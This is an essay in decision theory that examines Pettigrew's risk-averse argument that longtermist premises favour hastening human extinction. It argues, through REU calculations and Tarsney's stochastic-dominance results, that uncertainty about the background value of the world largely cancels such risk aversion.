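# Background uncertainty and Pettigrew's risk-averse argument about human extinction

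## Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion to hastening extinction

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making it a good one. Its supporters usually conclude that the world should spend far more on preventing human extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (*The Monist*, 2024; preprint 2022), Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argued that the usual case for this view depends on a questionable assumption about risk. If that assumption is replaced with a moderately cautious one, the same premises favour hastening extinction over delaying it. Pettigrew did not believe this conclusion and meant it as a challenge to longtermists. One objection is that, even granting his figures and his cautious rule, a person who is cautious about the value of the whole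 world, and very unsure how good or bad it is apart from the effects of their choice, will choose almost exactly as someone with no special caution would.

### Longtermism and expected utility

The usual argument starts from the size of the future. Its best-known statement is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), and Thornley's *Summary* of that paper gives the reasoning with numbers. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion lives a century, there are 10^14 future lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill put the figure at 10^24 or more when they include space settlement and digital minds. Spending $250 billion on health systems might lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about one in 2.2 million. Using the 10^24 figure, each $100 spent this way adds around 200 million lives in expectation,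 compared with 0.025 for the best charities that help people now.

Longtermists usually rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of an option's possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain but modest one. Pettigrew questions the multiplication step. In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson lists the rule as a separate claim on which the longtermist case rests, alongside claims about impartiality and adding up value across lives. Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their case for longtermism still holds under risk aversion.

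### A rule for the risk-averse

Pettigrew begins by pointing out that a theory of value does not settle how to choose. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the well-being they contain, but a donor can only choose between probability distributions over outcomes, and she needs a further theory to rank those. Expected utility theory is one candidate. Since the mid-twentieth century, many decision theorists have thought it too strict, because it does not allow someone to simply care more about how badly things might go.

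Expected utility theory can explain some caution by the fact that a second million is worth less to most people than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes this from caution about risk itself, using the example of two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but wants a very large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory has to describe both as people who value extra cups less, which is false of the second drinker. Pettigrew stipulates that the ten-billionth happy life-year adds as much value as the first, so any caution in his argument has to come from the rule for choosing.

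Maurice Allais supplied the classic evidence in 1953. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first preference requires 0.1 times the utility of $5 million to exceed 0.11 times the utility of $1 million. The second requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities satisfies both.

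Pettigrew adopts Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) as an alternative to expected utility. Buchak set it out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), building on work by John Quiggin. A choice from Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) shows how it works. One option gives two units of utility for certain, and the other is a coin toss that gives five or none. The toss has an expected utility of 2.5, so a risk-neutral person takes it. REU starts with the toss's worst outcome, zero, and adds the possible gain of five multiplied by R(p), a function of the probability p of getting that gain. If R(p) = p^1.5, then R(1/2) is about 0.35 and the toss is worth about 1.77, so a person with this R takes the certain two units. If R(p) = p, REU is the same as expected utility.

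For any number of outcomes, list their utilities from worst to best as u1, u2, up to un, and write P2 for the probability of getting at least u2, P3 for the probability of getting at least u3, and so on. Then

REU = u1 + R(P2) × (u2 − u1) + R(P3) × (u3 − u2) + … + R(Pn) × (un − u(n−1)).

R must be continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. Regrouping the terms gives an equivalent form in which the weight on each utility is R(the chance of at least this much) minus R(the chance of more than this much). An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability because, as Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the chance of getting something strictly better also enters the calculation. Pettigrew uses functions of the form R(p) = p^k. When k is above 1, the person is risk-averse, and outcomes at the top of her ranking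 lose weight while those at the bottom gain it.

### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum of money and three options. She can keep it, which preserves the status quo (SQ). She can give it to the Happy Future Fund (HFF), which works to reduce the risk of extinction and improve the prospects of future people. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation (QEF), which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity within the coming century.

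The future then takes one of four forms. In the long happy future, the population stays at ten billion for a billion years, and nearly everyone lives in extraordinary pleasure. One utile is one human life-year at that level, so this future is worth 10^19 utiles. The middling future covers everything from a long mediocre history to a shorter, happier one, and Pettigrew values it at 10^11. Extinction within the century is worth 10^4. In the long miserable future, a population of the same size suffers for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as pleasure is good, so this future is worth −10^19.

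Pettigrew makes the long happy future a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one, as a concession to longtermists, who expect the historical rise in well-being to continue. HFF lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-5, and QEF raises it by the same amount. In each case, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to their original values. (His prose describes the shift as one in ten thousand, but his formulas use 10^-5, the figure that yields his totals.) The last three columns below are calculated from his inputs.

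| Future | Value in utiles | Probability under SQ | Change if she gives to HFF | Effect on expected utility | Effect on REU at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | +1.01 × 10^-10 | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | 0.98999 | +10^-5 | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 10^-2 | −10^-5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | +1.01 × 10^-12 | −10 million | −15.2 million |
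| Total | | | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

By expected utility, then, a gift to HFF is worth about a billion utiles. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around seven thousand life-years, none of them at the extraordinary level that defines a utile. A gift to QEF has almost exactly the opposite effects to a gift to HFF, so it loses about a billion utiles. At k = 1.5 the order reverses, with QEF best, the status quo second and HFF last.

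A k this modest undoes a lead of a billion because a small change in probability matters in proportion to the slope of R at the point where the change falls. The slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1). HFF's extra chance of the long happy future falls at the top of the ranking, where p is about 10^-5. At k = 1.5 the slope there is 0.0047, so this extra chance counts for less than half of one per cent of what it did under expected utility. The extra chance of the long miserable future falls at the bottom. It reduces the probability of getting anything better than misery, and since that probability is close to 1, the slope there is about k, or 1.5. The extra chance of misery therefore gets about 316 times as much weight as the extra chance of happiness, which is only a hundred times larger.

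The same comparison gives the threshold for k. The two long futures cancel when 10^(−5(k−1)) equals 1/100, at k = 1.4, and the small gain to the middling future raises the threshold to about 1.41. Pettigrew states his result for k above 1.5, which is slightly higher than the result requires.

He calls this level of risk aversion moderate. At k = 1.6, a donor he names Sheila, who is deciding how many happy lives to add to the N utiles the universe holds anyway, would take 35 lives for certain over an even chance of 100 or none, and 4 for certain over a 10 per cent chance of 100. Plenty of people might choose that way, but those chances are sizeable, and the reversal depends on how R weights a chance of one in a hundred thousand. Other risk-averse functions reduce the weight of such a small chance far less. For example, R(p) = (p + p^2)/2 meets all of the conditions on R and values the even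 chance of 100 lives at 37.5, about the same as k = 1.41 does. But its slope near zero is one half, and with it HFF beats the status quo by about 490 million. A donor can therefore be cautious about even chances without accepting Pettigrew's ranking, which also requires giving almost no weight to very small chances of very good outcomes.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests the model by varying its inputs. He puts the probability of extinction at one in a hundred, lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six, but when k is at least 1.5, QEF beats HFF whatever the prior probability of extinction. The ranking also stays the same for any shift between one in ten million and one in a hundred. Counting animals and digital minds does not help HFF either. Multiplying every utility by the same factor does not change REU rankings, and if the extra minds would exist only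 in the longer futures, the gap between the charities widens.

The result is less robust to changes in what makes a future good. Art and science, for example, might add value to the long happy future beyond the pleasure people take in them, without anything equally bad being added to the long miserable one. Pettigrew finds that QEF stays ahead as long as such goods multiply the value of the long happy future by no more than about 2.5 at k = 1.5, or about 8.5 at k = 1.6. (Direct calculation from his inputs gives slightly higher limits, 2.9 and 9.) He is less sympathetic to the idea that the mere existence of human beings is valuable. He thinks their existence matters because of what they might do, such as making art or caring for one another, and that this potential goes unrealized in the long miserable future.

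A donation might improve the future as well as prolong it. To model this, Pettigrew supposes that both charities spend part of the money on improving the odds among the futures in which humanity survives. This multiplies the probability of the long happy future by 2n and that of the middling one by n, relative to the long miserable one. At k = 1.5, HFF soon ranks above QEF as n rises. At k = 1.7, QEF ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9. Pettigrew accepts that the ranking in this model is very sensitive to the exact degree of risk aversion.

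The result is at least as sensitive to the probability of the long miserable future. At k = 1.5, lowering that probability from one in ten million to about one in twenty-five million is enough to make HFF the better choice again, and nobody knows the probability to within a factor of three. A more risk-averse donor would reject HFF at a lower probability, so the result is better stated as a trade-off between how likely someone thinks a billion years of misery is and how much she dislikes risk.

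### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the conclusion applies only to risk-averse donors, but Pettigrew argues that it applies to everyone. In the preprint, Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he imagines eight hikers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. Their leader must decide, with no time to consult them, whether to attempt a section where her fall would badly injure them all. She knows that they all value reaching the summit equally and fear injury equally, but that three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though the other five would go on. He infers that when a choice may harm other people, the chooser should use a risk function based on theirs, with extra weight on the more risk-averse.

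This is a weaker version of Buchak's principle that someone choosing for another person should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude unless she knows that person's actual attitude. Pettigrew thinks her principle is too strict. A one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a gamble is not enough to rule out taking it for him, and a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens find the danger unacceptable. He would therefore give more risk-averse attitudes extra weight, but not a veto. Since the evidence suggests that most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he concludes that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose QEF.

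Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of everyone's risk functions as one way to combine attitudes, but this works against him. REU is linear in R, so if a group averages its members' risk functions, its REU is the average of theirs. On the figures in the table, a risk-neutral member counts HFF as 1,001 million utiles better than the status quo, while a member with k = 1.5 counts it as 8.9 million worse. If all the other members have k = 1.5, the risk-neutral need only one per cent of the total weight for the group to favour HFF. Pettigrew leaves the method of aggregation open, and another might serve him better, but giving extra weight to the cautious is not enough on its own.

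In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh reject the whole approach. They explain the hikers case by the leader's duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she does not know his attitude to risk. Future people raise a further difficulty, because present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties or wait and have a different child. The first would face even odds of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up bold. By the cautious child's attitude to risk she should wait, but by the bold child's she should not, so either choice is wrong by the attitude of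 the child she actually has.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew's formula does not fit the reason for adopting it. He describes two people with the same cautious risk function and two lotteries that merely swap their winnings. Their combined winnings are the same on every ticket, yet both people prefer the same lottery. Respecting their attitudes surely requires choosing that lottery, which means adding up each person's own REU. Pettigrew instead takes the REU of the total, which is the same for both lotteries. He cannot easily switch methods, because a person has an REU of her own only if she has some level of welfare in every outcome, and most of the people in the long futures would never exist if humanity died out soon. Pettigrew replied to an earlier draft in 2023 that people are owed a justification for the risk function,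 not for the choice made with it. Mogensen answers that consequentialism, the theory Pettigrew set out to test, provides no basis for owing people even that justification.

These criticisms do not affect the argument for a donor who is herself risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer her a separate reply. Whatever one's attitude to risk, any probability taken from the long miserable future is better moved to the middling or long happy futures than to extinction, so she might do better to work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. The realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as engineered pathogens or a great-power war, would also probably make a miserable future more likely. These are good reasons not to look for a real Quiet End Foundation. They give less support to a longtermist who donates only to preventing extinction, because Pettigrew's model ranks HFF below doing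 nothing, and that ranking does not depend on anyone being able to end humanity peacefully.

Pettigrew thinks that both conclusions, the one for risk-averse donors and the one for everybody, must be wrong, but he admits that he cannot say where the argument fails. He expects many readers to blame the consequentialism or the account of value that he borrowed from longtermists. In the *Monist* article, he writes, "I remain agnostic on the conclusion we should draw", and asks readers not to redirect their giving because of it.

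## How uncertainty about the rest of the world cancels risk aversion

Pettigrew's four-future model scores each future by the human life-years it would contain and leaves out everything else of value in the universe. His *Monist* article includes the rest only in the example of Sheila, a donor whose choices illustrate moderate risk aversion. In the main version of her choice, one option guarantees that 49 extra people will live happy lives after her death, and the other gives an even chance of 100 extra people or none. Each happy life adds one utile. If N is the background value, meaning the value of everything her choice does not affect, the first option leaves the universe with N + 49 utiles and the second with N or N + 100. The gamble has the higher expected utility by one utile, but Pettigrew calculates that Sheila chooses the guaranteed option at any k above 1.03. In the 2022 preprint,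 Sheila was a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves, and nothing corresponded to N.

If Sheila knows N, it doesn't affect which option has the higher REU. It raises each option's worst outcome by N and leaves the possible gains over that outcome unchanged, so the REU of both options rises by N. But nobody knows N, and this uncertainty changes the result.

### When N is uncertain

The effect is easiest to see at k = 2, which is more cautious than Pettigrew's argument requires. If two worlds are drawn independently from those an option might lead to, the chance that both exceed a given value is the square of the chance that one does. At k = 2, an option's REU is therefore the expected value of the worse of the two draws. With N known, the worse draw is N + 100 only if the gamble succeeds both times, which has probability 1/4. The gamble is therefore worth N + 25, well below N + 49.

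Now suppose that N is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000. Half the time the two draws have different values of N, and the worse world is the one with 1,000, whether or not the gamble succeeded there. The gamble adds 50 lives on average to that world. When both draws have the same N, it adds only 25 on average, because the worse draw is then one where the gamble failed, unless it succeeded in both. The average across the two cases is 37.5 lives. If N has n equally likely values, all at least 100 apart, the gamble adds 50 − 25/n lives on average, so Sheila should take it once n is above 25.

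REU weights a world by its rank among the possible worlds. If N is known, a failed gamble leaves Sheila in the worst world and a successful one leaves her in the best. But a failed gamble with a high N leaves a better world than a successful one with a low N when N might take any of thousands of values. Sheila can then infer very little about the world's rank from the gamble's outcome, so REU gives success and failure almost equal weight.

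### The general approximation

This does not depend on k = 2 or on Sheila's particular gamble. Let B be the background value and X the value an option adds to it, with the two independent. B has probability density f, and S(t) is the probability that B exceeds t. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) write REU for a continuous range of values as the lowest possible value plus the integral of R(the chance of exceeding t) over every t above that value.

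If X takes the value x, the total exceeds t whenever B exceeds t − x, which has probability S(t − x). When x is small compared with the spread of B, this is close to S(t) + x·f(t) − ½x²·f′(t). Averaging over the possible values of X gives

P(B + X > t) ≈ S(t) + E[X]·f(t) − ½E[X²]·f′(t),

where E[X] is the expected value of X. Applying R, and keeping terms up to the second order, gives

R(P(B + X > t)) ≈ R(S) + R′(S)·(E[X]·f − ½E[X²]·f′) + ½R″(S)·E[X]²·f².

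The last step is to integrate over t. The term R(S) becomes REU(B). The first-order term is E[X] multiplied by the integral of R′(S)·f, which is the total rise in R as the probability goes from 0 to 1. Every risk function rises from 0 to 1, so this integral equals 1, whatever R is. Integration by parts turns the integral of R′(S)·f′ into the integral of R″(S)·f², and the second-order terms then combine into the variance of X, E[X²] − E[X]². The result is

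REU(B + X) ≈ REU(B) + E[X] − ½·Var(X)·∫R″(S(t))·f(t)² dt.

A risk-averse person may put REU(B) far below the expected value of B, but REU(B) is the same for all her options and so cannot affect her choice. The options differ only in E[X], the quantity used to compare them in expected utility theory, and in the final term, the penalty for risk. This penalty shrinks as the background spreads out. Stretching B to ten times its width makes f a tenth as high, so the integral also falls to a tenth.

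This cancellation depends on the background being independent of the gamble's outcome. If the background tended to be worse when the gamble fails, failure would again occur mostly in the lowest-ranked worlds.

### How much uncertainty Sheila needs

Suppose B has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. At k = 2, R″ equals 2 and the penalty comes to Var(X)/(2√π·σ). Sheila's gamble has a variance of 2,500, so her penalty is about 705/σ. The gamble is ahead by one life in expectation, and she should take it once σ exceeds about 700 lives. The exact two-draw calculation agrees. (The figures below, and those for the charities further on, are new calculations from the definition of REU, not Pettigrew's own.)

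| σ, in happy lives | What the gamble adds to REU at k = 2 | What the safe option adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 49 |
| 100 | 43.2 | 49 |
| 500 | 48.6 | 49 |
| 705 | 49.0 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 49.9 | 49 |

An uncertainty of 700 lives is tiny for this purpose. Nobody knows even the number of people alive today that precisely, let alone the value of everything in the universe.

The table also affects what we can infer from Sheila's choices. At k = 1.6, she would accept 35 lives in place of an even chance of 100 only if she knew N. With a σ of 10,000, she would value the gamble at almost 50 lives, and no realistic k would lower that to 35. Someone who would settle for 35 must be ignoring the background, so her choice is poor evidence of how she would weigh the value of the whole world.

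### The two charities with a background

Comparing the Happy Future Fund (HFF) with the status quo (SQ) requires the exact calculation, because a payoff of 10^19 utiles is not small compared with the σ at which the ranking changes. The approximation overestimates that σ by a factor of about seventeen.

At k = 2, REU is again the expected value of the worse of two draws. Usually neither draw contains either of the two extreme futures, and the worse draw from a normal background is on average 0.56σ below the mean. If one draw contains the long happy future, the worse draw is almost certainly the other one, which on average equals the mean, so the long happy future raises the expected minimum by 0.56σ. Either draw could contain it, so each unit of probability that moves to the long happy future adds 1.13σ to REU. Similarly, each unit that moves to the long miserable future lowers REU by 2 ×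 10^19 − 1.13σ utiles.

HFF adds about 1.01 × 10^-10 to the probability of the long happy future and a hundredth of that to the probability of the long miserable one. The extra chance of misery costs 20.2 million utiles, and the small gain to the middling future gives back one million. For any σ well below 10^19 but far above 10^11, HFF's lead over SQ is therefore about

1.15 × 10^-10 × σ − 19.2 million utiles.

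This becomes positive when σ exceeds about 1.7 × 10^17 utiles, which is less than 2 per cent of the value of the long happy future. The effects of the Quiet End Foundation (QEF) are almost exactly opposite to HFF's, so QEF falls from first place to last at the same point. Under REU, the long happy future still counts at only about 2 per cent of its full value there, but that is enough because it is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable future, which counts double.

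| σ, in utiles | HFF's lead over SQ in REU at k = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −18 million |
| 10^17 | −8 million |
| 10^18 | +96 million |
| 10^19 | +725 million |
| 10^20 | +972 million |

Under expected utility, the lead is 1,001 million regardless of the background. At k = 1.5, the crossover is even lower, at about 6 × 10^16 utiles by numerical integration.

Assuming background uncertainty on the scale of 1.7 × 10^17 utiles requires a defence, unlike assuming uncertainty about 700 lives in Sheila's case. That many utiles is the value of ten billion people living in extraordinary pleasure for 17 million years. Whether a donor should be that unsure about the rest of the world depends on what she thinks it contains.

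### Pettigrew's "fixed amount"

Pettigrew comes close to this question when he argues that counting animals and digital minds would change little. He writes that, besides rescaling every utility, one can "add some fixed amount and everything remains the same". He is right, which is why a known N makes no difference to Sheila.

But the amount that a wider moral circle adds is uncertain. For example, no donation can affect the animals that lived before humans evolved, so their welfare is part of the background. Nobody knows which of them were conscious or whether their lives were good on the whole. A donor who counts them adds the same unknown quantity to every outcome, and her uncertainty about it adds to σ. Pettigrew does not consider minds whose welfare is both uncertain and beyond the donor's influence.

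Buchak's theory makes it difficult for a donor to leave out the rest of the world and score only what her gift changes, because REU can change when someone groups outcomes together. Thoma and Weisberg give the example of a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 utiles. At k = 2, its REU is 5/9. If someone merges the two lower outcomes into one and values it at its own REU of 1/4, the REU of the whole gamble drops to 4/9. Expected utility is the same either way. Buchak therefore applies REU only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on further facts about the world. An outcome worth N + 49, with N unknown, is not final in this sense.

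Thoma and Weisberg then applied this requirement to the Allais gambles, which had helped to motivate REU. They gave $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and set k at 2. Considered alone, the certain million has an REU of 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so REU ranks the certain million higher, as most people do. They then added normally distributed uncertainty about how the rest of the person's life would go, with a σ of only 0.2. The REU of the certain million fell to 0.887 and that of the gamble to 0.900. In both of Allais's pairs, REU now ranked the options as expected utility does. No k that they tried between 1 and 10 restored the usual preferences. At a σ of 0.1, a k between about 2.05 and 2.9 does restore them, but Thoma and Weisberg think nobody could reasonably be that sure how life will turn out. They also point out that Buchak accepts that, under some plausible assumptions,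 followers of the two theories make almost the same choices once outcomes include everything they care about.

### Background risk in economics

Economists working with rank-dependent utility, the theory on which Buchak built, had already found the same effect in choices about money. Quiggin's *Background risk in generalized expected utility theory* (2003) showed that, under a wide range of risk-averse rules that generalize expected utility, independent risks are complementary, meaning that bearing one makes another easier to accept. Standard results for expected utility imply the opposite.

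Freeman (2016), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, states a version of Quiggin's result that closely fits Pettigrew's model. If a person's utility is linear in wealth and she merges all her risks into a single distribution, a background risk with a zero or negative expected value makes her less risk-averse. In Pettigrew's model, utility is similarly linear in happy life-years.

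People do not seem to behave this way. Freeman cites experiments, surveys and data on investments in which background risk makes people more cautious. He explains this by saying that they evaluate risks in stages, first replacing the background risk with the certain amount they consider equally good and then evaluating the gamble. With linear utility, this removes the background from the decision, and Sheila's gamble would add 25 lives at k = 2 however uncertain she was about N. However, the staged rule can give different scores to two options with the same chances of every total value. Freeman also offers it as a description of behaviour, whereas Pettigrew needs a rule that people ought to follow.

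A later paper, *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024), covers rank-dependent utility and every other rule that respects stochastic dominance, which roughly means always preferring better chances of more money. Any such rule requires someone to accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 whenever her other wealth has a standard deviation above $200 and follows a logistic or Laplace distribution, both of which have thicker tails than the normal. For REU at k = 2 with a normal background, the approximation above gives a threshold of about $62.

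Ordinary investors face much more uncertainty than this. Mu and colleagues estimate that the value of $100,000 in an index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet in a survey they cite of bank clients with a median wealth above $10 million, 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets despite large background risks are either violating stochastic dominance or considering each bet in isolation. If they are considering each bet in isolation, their refusals give little support to Pettigrew's claim that most people, present and future, would want a risk-averse rule for the value of the whole world.

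## What Tarsney and Wilkinson showed, and how far it reaches

The calculations so far used particular risk functions, such as p^2 and p^1.5. A donor who still prefers the Quiet End Foundation (QEF) could respond by adopting a more cautious one. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, proved results that largely rule out this response. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) showed that enough background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value better by a standard that every risk function respects.

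### Stochastic dominance

That standard is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Tarsney's example is a pair of tickets on a single toss of a fair coin. The first pays $1 on heads, and the second pays $2 on tails. The first ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the second dominates it because both have the same chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.

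REU depends only on an option's chances of exceeding each level of value. The difference in REU between two options is the integral, over every t, of R of the first option's chance of exceeding t minus R of the second's. If the first option dominates, the integrand is never negative, and it is sometimes positive because R is strictly increasing. The first option therefore has the higher REU whatever R is. People who follow expected utility theory but give less and less weight to each extra unit of value must also prefer the dominant option.

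Tarsney proposes that any option is rationally permissible unless another dominates it. The objection to Pettigrew needs only the much less controversial claim that nobody should choose a dominated option, which Buchak's theory implies.

### How an uncertain background creates dominance

Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because the gamble has a better chance of saving two lives and doing nothing has a better chance of avoiding a loss.

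With an uncertain background, the gamble can change whether the total reaches any given level x. If it succeeds, it raises the total to at least x when the background is up to two lives short of x. If it fails, it drops the total below x when the background is less than one life above x. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x whenever the background is more likely to be in the two-life interval below x than in the one-life interval above it. This is true at every x if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives.

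Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem generalizes this. Choosing one option over another has expected gains and expected losses. If the ratio of gains to losses exceeds the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points within the range of the payoffs, the first option dominates.

The theorem requires the background's tails not to thin out too fast, because otherwise the ratio between neighbouring densities grows without limit. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, is about as thin-tailed as this condition allows. The background must also be wide compared with the payoffs. If its tails are suitable, widening it enough makes whichever option has the higher expected value dominant.

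A fairly narrow background is enough for everyday gambles. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. He uses a Laplace background with a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. Expected value favours the gamble when p is above 0.25, and with this background the gamble dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523.

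### Dominance between the two charities

Pettigrew's payoffs are far larger, so they need a far wider background. The figures for his charities here are new calculations from his inputs, not Tarsney's. Compared with the status quo (SQ), a gift to the Happy Future Fund (HFF) adds a small chance of the long happy future, which lifts the world above a level t if the background is within 10^19 utiles below t. It also adds a chance, a hundred times smaller, of the long miserable future, which drops the world below t if the background is within 10^19 utiles above t. HFF therefore improves the chance of exceeding t unless the background is more than a hundred times as likely to be in the interval above t as in the one below. The gain to the middling future also helps HFF, but too little to matter here.

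For a Laplace background with scale b, the density changes by a factor of e over each distance b. In the lower tail, the upper interval is e^(10^19/b) times as probable as the lower one, and the ratio is no higher anywhere else. HFF dominates SQ if this factor is at most 100, which requires

b ≥ 10^19 / ln 100 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 utiles.

Used alone, the Sufficiency Theorem gives a limit twice as high, because it compares densities across the full 2 × 10^19 utiles between the best and worst futures.

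Whether HFF dominates also depends on the shape of the background. The table gives the smallest interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) at which it dominates.

| Background | Interquartile range needed, in utiles |
|---|---|
| Cauchy (much heavier tails than Laplace) | 0.9 × 10^18 |
| Laplace | 3.0 × 10^18 |
| Normal | no range is enough |

The Laplace figure is the value of ten billion people living in extraordinary pleasure for 300 million years. The Laplace distribution's standard deviation is about eighteen times the σ at which HFF overtook SQ under REU at k = 2. With this wider distribution, the result holds for every risk function.

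At the same point, SQ dominates QEF. Pettigrew's argument that donors should defer to other people's caution then makes no difference, because the donor's combination of everyone's risk functions will rank HFF first as long as it is strictly increasing.

With a normal background, dominance always fails somewhere in the lower tail, where the density falls faster and faster. But if σ is 10^19 utiles, HFF reduces the chance of exceeding t only when t is more than about 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the background has about one chance in two million of being that low. A donor using R(p) = p^k would need a k of about a million to refuse HFF on those grounds. The failure disappears if she gives a probability of one in ten thousand to the background being Laplace with b = 10^19, because the thicker Laplace tail then outweighs the normal one in the region where dominance would otherwise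 fail.

The required width also depends on Pettigrew's other inputs. If the long happy future were only ten times as likely as the long miserable one, b would have to be 4.3 × 10^18. If it were only twice as likely, b would have to be 1.4 × 10^19. If both long futures were a thousand times larger, the required b would also be a thousand times larger, so a longtermist who expects humanity to settle the galaxy needs a wider background.

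An independent background cannot make QEF dominate HFF as long as HFF has the higher expected value. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz noticed independently of Tarsney that a background can create dominance, and he cites two results from their *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise* (2020). An independent background never removes dominance that already exists, and it never makes an option with the lower expected value dominant.

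### Very small probabilities

Tarsney thinks people may reasonably depart from expected value by refusing to give up a definite good for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one, and his Necessity Theorem shows when dominance allows this. Suppose one option saves s lives for certain and the other has a probability p of an enormous payoff. The second can dominate only if p is above roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background, however large the payoff is.

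He applies this to longtermism. If the same money could either save 100 lives or reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, the longtermist option probably dominates once the interquartile range is well above 10^11 lives. If it reduced the risk by only 10^-30, the range would have to exceed 10^32 lives. Below that, a donor could reasonably choose to save the 100 lives, even though the expected gain from reducing the risk might still be astronomical.

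Choosing HFF over SQ differs from these long shots because the donor gives up no certain good. HFF adds only about one in ten billion to the chance of the long happy future, but the extra chance of misery she accepts is a hundred times smaller, so the theorem's minimum probability is no obstacle. HFF also passes when compared with a certain good, such as Pettigrew's benchmark of saving a hundred children, which amounts to about 7,000 life-years. Dividing that by the Laplace range in the table gives a minimum probability of about 2 × 10^-15, which HFF easily exceeds.

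In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. His models assume expected-value maximization. They support longtermism if one is willing to act on minuscule probabilities, but on some plausible empirical views the case depends heavily on those probabilities. This dependence could make the Necessity Theorem relevant again for a real charity, though it does not affect Pettigrew's stylized one.

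### How uncertain is the value of the world?

Tarsney gives three reasons to think that our uncertainty about the total value of the universe has suitably thick tails. One is that, with thinner tails, someone would have to become boundlessly confident in one extreme total over another almost identical to it, although her evidence doesn't distinguish them. Another comes from cosmology. Using a prior over the curvature of space that some cosmologists have proposed, Tarsney shows that if the universe is finite, the probability density of its volume V falls only as V^(-5/3), far more slowly than an exponential. The number of beings with welfare presumably grows with the volume, and their average welfare might be positive or negative.

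This prior is so heavy-tailed that the expected volume is infinite. If value scales with volume and could be positive or negative, every option's expected value and REU become infinite or undefined, and the earlier approximation for REU no longer applies. Dominance still applies because it compares only probabilities.

His third reason is the most general. If someone is unsure which distribution is right, her overall distribution has a tail as thick as the thickest among those she takes seriously. This is why a small credence in a Laplace background was enough to make up for the thin tails of the normal one.

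The width is harder to establish. Tarsney points to the unknown welfare of past animals, the unknown number and welfare of beings elsewhere in the universe, and the outcomes of other people's choices. His one definite conclusion from these is that the interquartile range is at least about 10^9 times the value of saving a typical happy human life, "and perhaps very much larger".

This minimum is more than enough for Sheila's choice but far too small for HFF. Even if every saved life lasted seventy years at the level of pleasure that defines a utile, the minimum would be 7 × 10^10 utiles, about one forty-millionth of what the Laplace result requires.

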